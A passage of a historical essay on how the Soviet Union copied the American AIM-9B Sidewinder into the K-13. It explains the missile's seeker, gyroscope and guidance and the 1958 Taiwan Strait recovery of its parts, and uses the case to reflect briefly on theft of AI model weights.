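# The Soviet K-13 missile, copied from the American Sidewinder, and what it suggests about stolen AI model weights

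## What was the Sidewinder, and why did the Soviet Union want it?

The K-13 was a Soviet heat-seeking missile for fighter aircraft, closely copied from the American AIM-9B Sidewinder. In September 1958 Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese MiG fighters over the Taiwan Strait, the first successful use of guided air-to-air missiles in combat. In the best-known account, told in MiGFlug's *How a Dud Sidewinder Armed the Soviets*, a missile lodged in a MiG-17 without exploding and the Chinese recovered it intact. Soviet engineers studied what China had recovered, and in February 1960 the Soviet government ordered their copy into production. NATO called it the AA-2 "Atoll".

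The case raises the questions of why the Soviet Union could copy the missile so quickly, and whether a government that stole an AI model's weights would be in the same position as the Soviet engineers. An AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Developers store the weights in files, which can leak. The comparison is tempting because the missile, too, was small and nearly complete in itself, and was the product of years of other people's trial and error.

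### Radar and heat

An air-to-air missile is a rocket with a warhead that one aircraft fires at another and that can change course in flight. Fighters of the early 1950s had guns and unguided rockets, and the rockets were very poor at hitting aircraft. Smithsonian magazine's *Sidewinder* describes two American interceptors that fired 208 of them at a runaway drone in 1956 and missed with every one. William McLean, a physicist at the US Naval Ordnance Test Station at China Lake in the Mojave Desert, had realized a decade earlier, while working on rocket sights, that no sight could make an unguided rocket follow a target that turned after launch.

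Most missile designers of the late 1940s turned to radar, which sends out radio waves, picks up their echoes, and works through cloud. The equipment was too bulky for a small rocket, so the launching aircraft had to carry it, and the pilot had to keep it pointed at the target until the warhead went off.

Heat homing needs no transmitter. A jet engine's exhaust gives off strong infrared radiation, and a detector in the missile's nose can sense the direction it comes from. The detectors of the time were about the size of a dime, according to Invention & Technology's *Sidewinder* (1989), a history co-written by Howard Wilcox, one of the missile's designers. Since the missile transmits nothing, the pilot under attack gets no warning until it comes into view. But cloud blocks infrared, the sun can interfere with the detector, and the early Sidewinders worked only from behind the target, where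 the hot exhaust was in view.

### What Soviet fighters carried in 1958

The Soviet Union already had a radar-guided air-to-air missile, the K-5, in service by then. *RS-2 guided missile* (Placha Hetman, 2020) traces it to 1948, when a Soviet design office called KB-1 set up a group under the engineer Dmitry Tomashevich to work on "beam riding". In 1952 the project received more money and the more specific task of shooting down enemy bombers from behind in any weather. The first test missiles were ready that December, a full trial against a remote-controlled bomber followed in March 1955, and the Soviet military adopted the weapon in 1956.

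Ground controllers directed a fighter armed with beam-riding missiles towards the target. The pilot found the target on the aircraft's own radar, closed to two or three kilometres and fired. The radar kept a narrow beam on the target, a receiver in the missile's tail picked up the beam, and the controls kept the missile inside it. Because the missile could not find the target itself, the pilot had to keep the beam on the target until impact and could not manoeuvre in the meantime.

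To use the K-5, a fighter also had to be between 5,000 and 10,000 metres up, because the rocket motor lost thrust at greater heights and radar echoes from the ground upset the guidance at lower ones. The MiG-17PFU, the first fighter to carry the K-5, had four of the missiles and no guns, so a pilot who missed with all four had no other weapon. An improved version, in production from 1957, lowered the minimum height to 1,500 metres but needed a new radar, which the MiG-19PM carried. A fighter without the matching radar could not use the K-5 at all. An agile target could also outfly the missile, a fault that Placha Hetman still finds in the later RS-2US version.

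The K-5's designers meant it to hit a large bomber flying straight and level at 8,000 metres, and a steady beam may be good enough for that. Against other fighters the missile was close to useless. The programme did give Soviet industry practice, much of it painful. The factory that received the first order had never built a missile, and hundreds of the 3,000 or more it produced remained unfinished. Production of the improved version reached 13,700.

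### McLean's missile

The US Navy had asked its own designers for a similar weapon, a big radar-guided one that could hit a bomber from as far away as possible. It had considered infrared guidance but dropped it for three reasons, according to Young (2021) in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*: a pilot who had to see the target anyway would gain little over using guns, tests in the 1940s had shown trouble with lenses and reflections, and the early infrared designs were as heavy as the radar ones.

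McLean disagreed, mostly on practical grounds. Bombers would attack from above 20,000 feet, where there are few clouds. He also thought a guidance system that worked nine times out of ten was far better than a radar system too complicated to work reliably. He began work on a heat-homing device in 1947 and made a formal proposal in 1949.

McLean set strict limits on the design. According to Young, the missile was to be no larger than the Navy's existing 5-inch rocket, which most naval fighters and attack aircraft could already carry. It would use infrared guidance and a small warhead, with a proximity fuze to set it off near the target so that a direct hit was unnecessary. Lawson (2017), in *The Station Comes of Age*, the Navy's official history of China Lake, describes McLean's conviction that everything needed to direct the weapon belonged inside the missile and not on the aircraft. This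 principle probably matters most for what came later. The missile needed nothing from the aircraft after launch, so many kinds of aircraft, American and foreign, could carry it with little adaptation.

McLean also wanted crews to be able to treat the missile like ammunition, which they store until they fire it, rather than like an aircraft, which needs continual maintenance. It therefore had to be sturdy and very simple. The finished Sidewinder had seven vacuum tubes and about two dozen moving parts, though Tom Amlie, who worked on it as a young lieutenant, counted only five in flight. In June 1955, the team took it to an Air Force base for a contest against the Falcon, a rival missile from Hughes Aircraft. The Sidewinder team asked for a flashlight and a small electrical meter as test equipment, while the Falcon's test equipment filled a wall forty feet long.

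Nobody in Washington had ordered this work. For the first years McLean ran it on the laboratory's discretionary money and on funds meant for fuzes. He called it "Local Fuze Project 602", on the pretext that a heat-seeking nose is a fuze that brings the missile closer before it detonates. Ron Westrum, who wrote a book on the project, told Smithsonian magazine that fewer than 25 people took part at the beginning. The small team that became part of the Sidewinder legend existed only in those early years. After a visiting admiral, William Parsons, backed the missile in 1951, the first instalment of three million dollars arrived. By 1953 more than two hundred people were working on it at China Lake, and about as many at other laboratories and contractors.

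For a long time the missile did not work, and a dozen or so test shots missed. Wilcox then had two identical missiles prepared with great care. The first also failed, but its radioed data showed that it had lost the target when the rocket motor burned out. This suggested that the acceleration had snapped the pins holding back a locking device on the gyroscope. The team fitted stronger pins to the second missile and fired it on 11 September 1953. It passed close enough to a drone for Wilcox to report a hit. The distance was six inches according to Invention & Technology, and two feet according to This Day in Aviation's *11 September 1953*.

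Accounts also differ on the date of the first success. Most give 11 September, but Young gives 4 September. A missile first struck a target about four months later, with a direct hit on the engine of a drone bomber.

The Navy approved production of the Sidewinder in March 1955 and released it to the fleet at the start of 1956. By July, it was in full service on carriers. *Notable Achievements of the Naval Weapons Center* (Kistler and Glen, 1990) puts the whole development at about $21 million and seven years from the first funding. Manufacturers built only 240 of the initial model. They mass-produced the next one, then called the Sidewinder 1A and later the AIM-9B, and had made more than 80,000 by 1962, according to the reference page *Raytheon (Philco/General Electric) AAM-N-7/GAR-8/AIM-9 Sidewinder*. Including all later versions and foreign production, the total exceeds 200,000.

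### Why it was worth copying

Comparing the Sidewinder with the Soviet K-5 suggests why Moscow wanted it. The two missiles weighed about the same, roughly 70 kilograms for the AIM-9B Sidewinder and 83 for the later K-5, but the Sidewinder needed much less equipment on the aircraft. The K-5 needed a radar and a fighter built around that radar, and its pilot could not turn away after firing. The Sidewinder needed only a rail and some wiring. Its pilot had to get behind the target but was free to leave after firing.

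The fighting over the Taiwan Strait had just shown that a cheap missile added to an older fighter could beat a better, Soviet-built one. The Taiwanese flew F-86 Sabres, which Lawson considers no match for the Soviet-built MiG-17. The Americans equipped the Sabres with Sidewinders in a crash programme, and on 24 September 1958 Taiwanese pilots scored four kills with six of the missiles.

The conditions of that test also favored the missile. Young points out that the Chinese pilots did not know the weapon existed, that the cold air at high altitude made their exhausts stand out, and that by luck nobody fired with the sun or bright cloud in the way. Over Vietnam, after 1965, the hit rate fell to between 10 and 15 percent. Soviet planners in late 1958 had no such figures to temper their interest.

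### Having, making and designing

Reverse engineering means working out from a finished object how it functions and how to make it. The usual obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and can't fully learn from documents or the object itself. At China Lake, an engineer named Rod McClung taught a group of women to build electronics from hobby kits, and once they were good at it he had them assemble the missile's heat-seeking noses. Anyone who opened one of those noses could see how the parts fitted together, but would still have needed practice to assemble them with a steady enough hand.

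The gyroscope pins are an example of the opposite kind. The designers arrived at them after a dozen failed firings, but a copier only had to measure the pins and make them equally strong. Copying a finished device gives the copier many of its designers' lessons without the failures, but also without the reasons. The copier may discover those reasons only later, when trying to use a faster motor that accelerates the missile harder.

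Using a missile, manufacturing it and designing its successor are separate abilities. In 1958 Taiwan's pilots could fire the Sidewinder, but Taiwan depended on the United States for more when its supply ran out. Manufacturing the missile takes a factory, the right materials, and workers who can make detectors in large numbers without losing quality. Several NATO countries managed this with American licences and help, but the Soviet Union had to do it without either. Designing a successor is harder still, because it requires knowing why each part is the way it is and what will go wrong if it changes. When the Sidewinder was used in combat in September 1958, China Lake had already spent two years working on a more capable version, so anyone who obtained the missile that month got a design its makers were replacing.

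With model weights, the gaps between these abilities are different sizes. A thief who has the file can make as many exact copies as they have storage for, at almost no cost and without a factory. Running the model still requires suitable chips. Training a better one also requires chips, plus data, methods and experienced people, and most of that is not in the file.

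## How did the AIM-9B find and follow a jet?

The AIM-9B Sidewinder was a tube 2.83 metres long and 12.7 centimetres across, with four small movable fins near the nose and four larger fixed ones at the tail. The nose held the seeker, the unit that detects the target's heat and measures its direction. Behind the seeker were the machinery that moved the front fins, a 4.5-kilogram warhead, an infrared proximity fuze and the rocket motor.

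Before firing, the pilot approached the target from behind and pointed the aircraft at it until the missile's seeker picked up the target's heat. Early test pilots checked this on a small voltmeter in the cockpit. The designers then added a wire from the missile that fed the signal into the pilot's headset, where it made a growl, according to Smithsonian magazine. After launch, the motor burned for 2.2 seconds and added about 1.7 times the speed of sound to the speed the missile already had from the aircraft. The missile coasted for the rest of its flight and could steer for about 20 seconds.

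### From hot metal to an electrical signal

The missile homed mostly on hot metal. The parts inside a jet engine and its tailpipe reach 1,000 to 2,000 kelvin and radiate most strongly at infrared wavelengths of about 1 to 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre (Hpasp, 2016, *History of the Electro-Optical Guided Missiles*). The detector was a small cell of lead sulphide, whose electrical resistance changes when infrared of roughly those wavelengths falls on it. The plume of gas behind the aircraft is cooler and radiates at longer wavelengths. Later missiles could follow the plume because they used other detector materials and cooled them. The AIM-9B's detector was uncooled, so the missile needed a view up the tailpipe.

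The radiation entered through a glass dome two and a half inches across. Behind it was a small telescope with two mirrors. A doughnut-shaped main mirror reflected the radiation forward onto a smaller mirror, which sent it back to a focus on the telescope's centre line. Folding the light path kept the telescope short enough to fit in the missile's nose. At any moment the telescope covered a patch of sky only 4 degrees wide, but it could swing up to 25 degrees away from the missile's axis.

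A bare detector at the focus would have registered something hot within those 4 degrees without showing where it was. The missile therefore had a reticle, a patterned disc that spun in front of the detector. In the simple version that Hpasp describes, half of the disc has alternating clear and opaque spokes, and the other half is an even grey that lets through half of the radiation. The spokes chop the radiation into rapid pulses while the target's image falls on their half of the disc, and the pulses stop when the grey half comes round. With five spokes on the half-disc and 100 turns a second, the detector receives 100 bursts a second, and the pulses within each burst come at a rate of 1,000 per second. The AIM-9B's reticle turned only 70 times a second.

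The timing of the bursts gives the target's direction. If the image moves from the left of the centre to the right, each burst arrives half a turn later. The electronics get the direction by comparing the bursts with a reference signal that marks the spinning disc's position. When the target is exactly in the centre, the bursts stop and the error signal falls to zero.

The pattern also helps separate a jet from its background. A distant tailpipe makes an image small enough to fit between two spokes, so the turning disc alternately blocks it completely and lets it through. A bright cloud's image covers several spokes, so the amount of radiation that gets through hardly changes. An electronic filter that passes only signals near the pulse rate then removes most of the cloud's signal. Hpasp adds that real reticles had a chequered pattern, which worked better than plain spokes against wide sources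 such as clouds and lakes.

Published descriptions of the optics differ on whether the smaller mirror was tilted. Kopp (1994), in *The Sidewinder Story*, reports that it sat at a slight tilt, so its rotation swept the field of view around in a cone. Hpasp's account has no tilted mirror, but its drawing comes from a 1961 General Dynamics patent, not from the AIM-9B, so Kopp may well be right. In both versions, the detector produces a pulsed signal whose strength rises and falls once per turn, and the timing gives the jet's direction.

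### Why a spinning mirror measures the right thing

McLean's main idea, which he began to develop in 1947, was to make the optics into a gyroscope, a fast-spinning wheel whose axis keeps pointing in the same direction even when the frame around it turns. In the Sidewinder, the mirrors, the reticle and a permanent magnet spun together as one wheel. The wheel sat in pivoted rings, so the missile could pitch and swerve around it while the telescope kept pointing at the same spot in the sky.

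To turn a gyroscope's axis, something has to apply a twisting force, or torque, and the axis then turns at a rate proportional to that torque:

torque = H × turning rate

Here H is the wheel's angular momentum, which stays constant as long as the wheel keeps the same speed. In the Sidewinder, coils around the spinning magnet supplied the torque. When the target drifted off centre, the error signal sent a current through the coils, which turned the magnet and its attached mirrors towards the target. The current had to keep flowing as long as the target kept moving across the sky.

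The current needed to keep the telescope on the target was therefore proportional to how fast the direction to the target was changing, so the missile did not have to calculate that rate separately. A telescope bolted to the missile's body would have measured the target's angle relative to the missile's nose, and that angle also changes whenever the missile turns. The designers would have needed extra instruments to measure the missile's own motion and a circuit to subtract it.

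McLean encouraged work on five seekers at China Lake, labeled A to E. According to Invention & Technology, this arrangement, the A seeker, won because its gyroscope worked independently of the missile's roll, the rotation about its long axis. The missile avoided a good deal of circuitry because it had to determine only how the target was moving, not its own position.

### Proportional navigation

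The simplest way for a missile to chase a jet is to point straight at it. If the jet is flying across the missile's path, the missile then follows a curve that ends behind the jet, turning hardest at the end. A better course is to head for where the jet will be.

Sailors have long had a test for such a course. If another ship stays at the same bearing while it appears to grow, the two ships are going to collide. The line of sight, the imaginary straight line from one to the other, is getting shorter without turning. A missile can use the same test in reverse: whenever the line of sight turns, the missile turns in the same direction until the line stops turning. This rule is proportional navigation, and textbooks write it as

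a = N × Vc × (rate of change of the line of sight)

where a is the missile's sideways acceleration, Vc is the closing speed between missile and target, and N is a constant that the designer chooses, usually between 3 and 5.

Suppose N is 4, the closing speed is 300 metres per second, and the line of sight is turning at 0.05 radians (nearly 3 degrees) per second. The missile should then accelerate sideways at 4 × 300 × 0.05 = 60 metres per second squared, about six times the acceleration of gravity.

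If the target is 2,000 metres away at that moment, a turning rate of 0.05 radians per second means it is drifting sideways, relative to the missile, at 100 metres per second. With a little under seven seconds left, an unsteered missile would miss by more than 600 metres. With steering, most of the correction comes early. For N = 4 and a target that flies straight, the line of sight turns a quarter as fast once half of the remaining time has gone, and the required acceleration has fallen from 6 g to 1.5 g. If N were 2, the turning rate would never fall, so designers choose a larger value.

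The AIM-9B followed this rule only approximately. It amplified the current that turned the gyroscope and used it to drive the fins, without measuring the closing speed. Hpasp notes that the result is exactly proportional only if the airspeed stays constant, but judges it equally effective. The numbers above may explain why. If the missile multiplied the turning rate by a fixed 1,200, N would be 4 at a closing speed of 300 metres per second, 3 at 400, and 5 at 240, and all three values of N work.

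In test firings, the missile stayed stable in the last moments before impact, though some specialists had predicted that proportional navigation would make it unstable. The designers fixed small heat sources to the wing tips of target drones, and the missiles usually knocked these off without otherwise damaging the drone. Wilcox put the average miss against a pinpoint source at an inch or two. He was not a neutral judge, but the lack of other damage to the drones supports his estimate.

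### Fins without an autopilot

Pistons driven by hot gas moved the fins in response to the gyroscope's signal. The gas came from a small charge of slow-burning fuel, called the gas generator, which also powered the electronics in place of a battery. Once the charge had burned out, the missile could no longer steer.

Setting the fins to the right angle was difficult because a fin at a given angle pushes much harder at high speed or in dense air than at low speed or high up. *Missile Guidance and Control*, a US Navy textbook, describes the usual solution, an autopilot. In most missiles, accelerometers and additional gyroscopes measure the missile's own motion, circuits combine these measurements with the guidance signal, and amplifiers drive the fins accordingly.

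McLean's fin mechanism applied a set torque to the fin rather than turning it to a set angle. The fin turned until the push of the air balanced the torque, so it turned less in dense air or at high speed than in thin air or at low speed.

The same torque on the fin produces about the same turn at any speed and height, until the air is so thin that the fin reaches the end of its travel. To see why, let q be the pressure of the airflow, which depends on the air's density and the missile's speed. The air resists the fin with a torque of roughly k₁ × q × angle, where k₁ is a constant that depends on the fin's shape. If the mechanism applies a torque T, the fin settles at an angle of T / (k₁ × q). The missile's sideways acceleration is roughly k₂ × q × angle, where k₂ is another constant. Substituting the angle gives (k₂ / k₁) × T, which doesn't depend on q. The team liked to boast that its missile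 was independent of aerodynamics. McLean had even wanted plain rectangular fins, which dismayed his aerodynamicist, Lee Jagiello, who eventually got the front edges swept back.

The missile also had to limit its roll, or spin about its long axis, because a fast roll kept changing which pair of fins should receive each steering command. Other missiles of the period used further gyroscopes and controls to hold the roll steady. The Sidewinder used rollerons, small metal wheels set in hinged flaps, one on each tail fin. Notches in the rim caught the passing air and spun the wheel. On the Soviet copy, the wheels reached 40,000 to 60,000 turns a minute, according to Missilery.info, an online missile reference. When the missile began to roll, the gyroscopic effect of the wheel pushed the flap out into the airstream, and the air pushed back against the roll. This slowed the roll enough for the guidance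 to work but did not stop it completely. The idea came from Sidney Crockett, a shop foreman who, Lawson records, had only a high-school education.

One test showed that the Sidewinder needed its rollerons. Air Force officials wanted proof that the missile worked above 50,000 feet, where no drone could fly, so the China Lake team fired six rockets from the ground as targets and sent up six aircraft to shoot Sidewinders at them. The pilots reported that all the missiles had homed on their targets. Photographs that became available months later, after the Air Force had written its formal requirements for the missile, showed that every one had missed. The team had taken off the rollerons, and without them the missiles were unstable in the thin air.

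### The limits of the design

The AIM-9B was designed to hit bombers, and it needed favourable conditions to hit anything more agile. The pilot had to be within roughly 30 degrees of the target's tail. The reference page *Raytheon (Philco/General Electric) AAM-N-7/GAR-8/AIM-9 Sidewinder* gives a usable range of 900 metres to 4.8 kilometres, but the maximum depended heavily on altitude. Hpasp, citing an official data sheet, puts it at 1.8 kilometres at sea level and 10.6 kilometres at a height of 15 kilometres, where thin air slows a coasting missile much less.

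Turning targets were hard to attack, partly because the pilot could not launch while pulling more than 2 g, and following an enemy through a hard turn takes more than that. Soviet rules for the K-13 lowered the limit to 1.6 g above 12 kilometres.

The seeker could also turn only at a limited rate, which Kopp gives as 11 degrees per second. Hpasp gives 8, but in a passage that cites Kopp's article, so 11 is probably the better figure. If an aircraft crosses at 200 metres per second one kilometre ahead of the missile, the line of sight to it turns at 0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees, per second, and the seeker loses it. The same crossing speed turns the line of sight faster at shorter range, which is part of the reason the missile had a minimum range.

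The AIM-9B could turn at up to 12 g, but in practice its users had to treat it as a weapon against aircraft that flew more or less straight. In theory, with a navigation constant of N = 4, a missile needs about twice the target's acceleration at the end of the chase, so 12 g should be enough against an aircraft in a 6 g turn. But the theory assumes that the missile responds instantly and keeps its speed, and the AIM-9B slowed down as soon as its motor burned out.

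Other sources of heat could draw the missile away from its target. The sun is only half a degree across, so its image was small enough that the reticle did not filter it out, and it was far brighter than any tailpipe. The bright edges of clouds could also attract the seeker. Kopp writes that the AIM-9B very often locked on to the sun or clouds and then flew on without guidance. Young writes that heat sources on the ground could also mislead it, a serious problem at low altitude over Southeast Asia. The Soviet copy had the same weakness, and Missilery.info reports that at night even the moon could mislead it.

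A pilot who knew these limits could often escape by turning hard or flying towards the sun. Few of them would have been obvious to someone who only examined the missile on a bench. The 4-degree view and the 25-degree swing are easy to measure there, but it takes many flights to find out how often a cloud will fool the seeker, because that depends on the weather and the angle of the light.

### How many parts?

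The two common counts of the Sidewinder's moving parts are two dozen, from Invention & Technology, and five, from Amlie. The first is more reliable because it is attributed to Wilcox, and it is close to the 20 that Soviet engineers found when they took a Sidewinder apart, according to Hpasp. Amlie's count must leave something out, since the rollerons alone had four wheels on four moving flaps. He was probably counting only the guidance unit.

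The number of vacuum tubes, the glass valves that amplified signals before transistors, is less certain. Invention & Technology gives seven, as did Amlie in a 1980 interview that Lawson quotes, but Amlie was describing the "early" Sidewinder. The production model may have had more. Hpasp, citing Westrum's book, gives fourteen for the AIM-9B, nine of which worked during flight. Even fourteen was fewer than the dozens in the rival Falcon.

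### What the object showed and what it hid

For someone copying the missile, the number of parts matters less than how much they can tell from each part about how it was made. An engineer with a complete AIM-9B, a workshop and a chemical laboratory could learn the following.

| Part | What taking it apart shows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dome and mirrors | Shape, spacing, type of glass | How accurate the surfaces must be, and how the makers aligned them |
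| Reticle | The complete pattern | Why the designers preferred it to other patterns |
| Detector | Size, position, wiring and main material | How to prepare a sensitive cell, and how to sort good cells from bad |
| Gyroscope | Layout, weights, magnet and coils | How finely to balance it, and what each damper is for |
| Electronics | The circuit and the value of each component | How far each value can vary before the missile fails |
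| Fin mechanism | Pistons, valves and linkages | The reason for controlling torque instead of angle |
| Gas generator and motor | Casing, nozzle and the shape of the charge | How to manufacture charges that burn evenly every time |
| Rollerons | Nearly everything about their form | How much imbalance the seeker can tolerate |
| Whole missile | How the sections fit together | Which tests a finished missile has to pass |

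The middle column describes nearly the whole principle of guidance. The AIM-9B had no stored program. It steered according to how its mirror, magnet, coils and fins were connected, and an engineer who traced those connections and understood gyroscopes could work out the rest. McLean distrusted electrical connectors, which wore out with use, so he put the seeker and the movable fins in a single package at the front. This layout also helped copiers, because that package contained the entire path from the glass dome to the fins, with no part of it on the aircraft or in the tail.

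Some of the visible features still took work to uncover. The makers had packed the electronics into a compartment 45 centimetres long and set them in plastic to protect them from the shock of launch, so anyone tracing the circuit first had to get the components out undamaged. The fin mechanism's most original feature was that it had no autopilot, and an engineer used to other missiles might have looked for the missing instruments before seeing that the design did not need them. Once an engineer understands the torque balance, however, it is easy to reuse in a different missile.

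The last column of the table is harder, and China Lake's own troubles show how much belongs there. The gyroscope wobbled when the signal became too strong, until the designers added a damper, which a copier could reproduce as easily as the stronger gyroscope pins. For a time a vibration also drowned out the tracking signal, and the team eventually traced it to unbalanced rollerons. This fix is much harder to learn from the missile itself. A copier can measure the balance of one wheel, or a few, but can't tell from that whether the precision is essential or an accident of manufacture. To be safe, the copier has to match everything as closely as possible, including dimensions that do not matter, which makes production slower and more expensive.

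The detector was probably the hardest part to understand by examining the missile. A chemist can identify lead sulphide fairly easily, but a cell's sensitivity depends on how its makers prepared the thin layer of material, and the finished layer reveals little about the procedure. Even the Sidewinder's designers found that their detectors behaved strangely under some conditions. A country that already made such cells would have been far better placed to copy the detector than one that had to start from the sample.

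Amlie praised the early Sidewinder as simple and reliable, saying that its sophistication "stayed in the mind of the designer" and never got into the hardware. His remark also applies to copiers, who can easily reproduce simple hardware but can learn little from it about the alternatives the designers tried and rejected, such as the B, C, D and E seekers.

A captured missile also came without the testing that had shaped its design. At China Lake, an engineer named Bob Hummer built a device that recorded 24 channels of radio data from a missile in flight and printed them as a photograph, which the team could read less than an hour after a firing. Sometimes they designed and built a new component in one day and tested it in flight the next. With a single seeker, a copier could repeat some of the team's simpler demonstrations, such as connecting it to the antenna of an old radar van and letting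 it follow a person with a lighted cigarette. But some faults appeared only in flight. The charge in the gas generator, for example, burned properly on the bench but failed in the air, so a factory that tested its copies only on the ground could have approved a whole batch that would not steer.

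## How did a Sidewinder reach Moscow?

The United States sent Sidewinders to Taiwan in August 1958, during a crisis over Quemoy and Matsu, small islands just off the coast of mainland China. Chiang Kai-shek's government still held them after losing the Chinese civil war and retreating to Taiwan. Over the summer the communist government in Beijing moved fighters to airfields within reach of Taiwan, and on 23 August its artillery began bombarding Quemoy.

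China's MiG-17s flew higher and faster than Taiwan's F-86 Sabres, so Chinese pilots could often stay out of range of the Sabres' guns and choose when to attack. A missile with a range of a few kilometres would remove much of that advantage. The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait* calls it surprising that Washington shared such a new weapon, and suggests that it did so out of alarm about the MiG-17.

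Alert 5, a military aviation news site, dates the delivery of the missiles and their launch rails to 18 August, five days before the bombardment began. The missiles, still officially secret, arrived by air at the Hsinchu base, according to a Chinese-language article excerpted on the blog Bayou Renaissance Man (2016). The crash programme to fit them to the Sabres was apparently code-named Black Magic. According to some accounts, Taiwanese pilots also practised against American F-100 fighters standing in for MiG-17s.

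### The battle over Wenzhou Bay

On the morning of 24 September, a Taiwanese RF-84F reconnaissance aircraft flew to photograph the area around Wenzhou Bay, on the mainland coast well north of Quemoy. Eighteen Sabres escorted it, four of them carrying two Sidewinders each. Six Sabres arrived ahead of the others at about 10:34. A few minutes later, ground controllers told them that Chinese J-5s, MiG-17s built in China, were within 37 kilometres.

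The Sabres came up behind the Chinese formation unnoticed. Their leader, Lieutenant Colonel Li Shu-Yuan, and another pilot, Lieutenant Qian Yi-Qiang, each fired one missile, and two J-5s fell in flames. The remaining Chinese pilots turned to fight only after Lieutenant Fu Chun-Xian had scored two more hits. More Chinese fighters then attacked from another direction. At about 10:43 the RF-84F made a single pass over its target and headed home.

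The Taiwanese shot down four MiGs with six missiles and, by Alert 5's count, another five with guns. The War Zone first reported ten kills for the day and later corrected this to nine. Taiwan also claimed two probable kills. The four Sabres had only eight missiles between them, so the circulating claim that Sidewinders shot down 25 MiGs that day can't be right.

All of these numbers come from Taiwan's side. Wikipedia's *1958 air battles around Fujian Province* notes that both sides claimed victory in that year's air battles and that they disagree on when the battles began (29 July for Beijing, 14 August for Taipei). Pilots in fast fights often claim more kills than they score, so the true Chinese loss on 24 September may have been below nine. The following year, some Soviet officials wanted to stop work on the copy because they thought the Sidewinder had done poorly over China. Taiwan's figure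 of four hits from six shots is hardly a poor result, so these officials had presumably heard of more misses than Taiwan reported.

### What China recovered

The fighting took place over the mainland coast, so a missile that missed and failed to destroy itself could easily come down on Chinese soil. Chinese searchers probably collected the remains of several Sidewinders there, and one more may have come back stuck in a MiG. This account fits the rest of the evidence better than the famous story of a single intact missile.

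The famous story has some support. The War Zone repeats it, though more cautiously than most, writing that at least one missile hit a MiG-17 without detonating and that the Chinese removed the "wreckage" after the jet returned to base. Russian accounts include it too. But the versions differ on the date, either 24 or 28 September, and on the aircraft, usually a MiG-17 or J-5 but sometimes an older MiG-15. Neither The War Zone nor Missilery.info names the pilot or the airfield. Popular histories also copy from one another, so the story's frequent repetition is weak evidence that it is true.

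The date matters because there were so few missiles. If Taiwan's figures for 24 September are right, only two of the six missiles failed to bring down an aircraft. One could have lodged in a MiG and the other could have fallen to the ground, which would account for both. The later date implies a second engagement with Sidewinders, and more firings would help explain how China got so many parts.

A missile that really did stick in a MiG is unlikely to have been intact. By the time a Sidewinder reached its target it had burned about 20 kilograms of propellant and weighed about 50. At a closing speed of 300 metres per second, its energy of motion would be

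½ × 50 × 300² = 2.25 million joules,

which is about that of a one-tonne car travelling at 240 kilometres an hour. The glass dome, the mirrors and the gyroscope are at the front, so they would take the blow first. A pilot might still land with the missile in a wing or the tail. The motor casing and the rollerons at the back could have come through almost undamaged, while the seeker, which a copier needed most, had the worst chance of surviving.

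According to Missilery.info, there was a second find: a Sidewinder that a Taiwanese pilot fired during a clash on the coast, and that fell without exploding into the mud of a rice field. The site dates this to "early 1958", before the missile from the MiG-17, and says the rice-field missile reached the Soviet Union through China. The date must be wrong, because Taiwan had no Sidewinders until August. But the find is quite believable, since wet mud would stop a falling missile more gently than the frame of an aircraft would, and the missile may have come down in the autumn and been misdated.

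According to other Russian accounts, quite a few missiles missed their targets, failed to self-destruct and landed in China, where searchers gathered almost all the parts of three of them. This version matches what arrived in Moscow. The Soviet engineers received around 2,000 pieces, in varying states of damage, and had to start by sorting them, which one complete missile would not have required. It would also explain the later dispute over missing parts.

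Three broken missiles might be more useful to a copier than one whole one. Engineers with a single sample hesitate to cut it open, but with three they can saw up one gyroscope and measure another. If the same part differs noticeably between two missiles that both worked, the difference is probably harmless. Engineers can make that comparison only for parts that survived in more than one missile.

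### Bargaining between allies

The missiles belonged to China, and by the autumn of 1958 China had become wary of sharing military projects with Moscow. *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024) describes two quarrels that summer. The first began in April, when the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed a joint radio station in China to communicate with submarines in the Pacific. The station would cost about 110 million roubles, of which the Soviet Union would pay 70 percent. Mao wanted the station and Soviet technical help, but he insisted that China pay for the station and own it.

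The second quarrel was worse. In June the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, asked for Soviet help in building warships. The Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, brought Moscow's reply on 21 July, a proposal for a joint Soviet-Chinese fleet. Mao told him that the Soviet leaders were no different from Stalin and took the Chinese for savages who could not modernize by themselves. He also asked whether Moscow would refuse to help if China refused joint management. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later blamed Yudin for garbling the message but admitted that he himself had underestimated Chinese national feeling. A few weeks after Yudin's meeting with Mao, China had a Sidewinder that the Soviet Union wanted.

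China and the Soviet Union were still cooperating extensively. More than 2,400 Soviet specialists were working in China, and in January 1958 the Soviet Union had delivered two R-2 ballistic missiles. The Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, a collection of archival documents introduced by the historian Austin Jersild, describes the October 1957 agreement behind this aid, in which Moscow promised China a prototype atomic bomb, missiles and the related technology. In working-level talks, the two sides argued about the quality of Soviet blueprints, the training of Chinese technicians and who should pay. Qian Xuesen, who led the Chinese delegation in those talks, had earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and worked at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. China therefore had at least a few people who could recognize the value of a captured American missile.

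The Soviet Union and China each withheld military technology from the other. Pantsov and Pivovarov report that a Soviet directive of 30 June 1958 allowed officials to show a visiting Chinese military delegation some secret equipment, including encryption machines, but not working models of atomic weapons or missile technology for ships. Moscow was also stalling on the atomic bomb it had promised China.

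The Soviet government learned that China had at least one Sidewinder and asked for it. The request seemed modest to Moscow. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that the Soviet Union had given China tanks, artillery, rockets and aircraft, and had put almost its whole defence industry at China's disposal. The Chinese agreed only after some persuasion. In return, the two sides were to share what they learned from the missile. EurAsian Times, a defence news site, likewise describes the designs China later received as its reward for helping to obtain the Sidewinder.

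In November 1958, 31 Soviet specialists from 17 organisations travelled to China to examine the finds. They included engineers from OKB-134, the Moscow design bureau under Ivan Toropov that went on to make the copy. So many organisations were probably involved because even a missile less than three metres long drew on many separate trades, from infrared detectors and gyroscopes to fuzes and rocket propellant. The Soviet Union already had people working in those trades whom it could send.

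On 28 November, only nine weeks after the battle over Wenzhou Bay, the Soviet government ordered OKB-134's factory to copy the missile and prepare to manufacture it. The parts did not arrive in Moscow until around the end of the year, so the government presumably based its decision on what the specialists had seen in China.

### The missing parts

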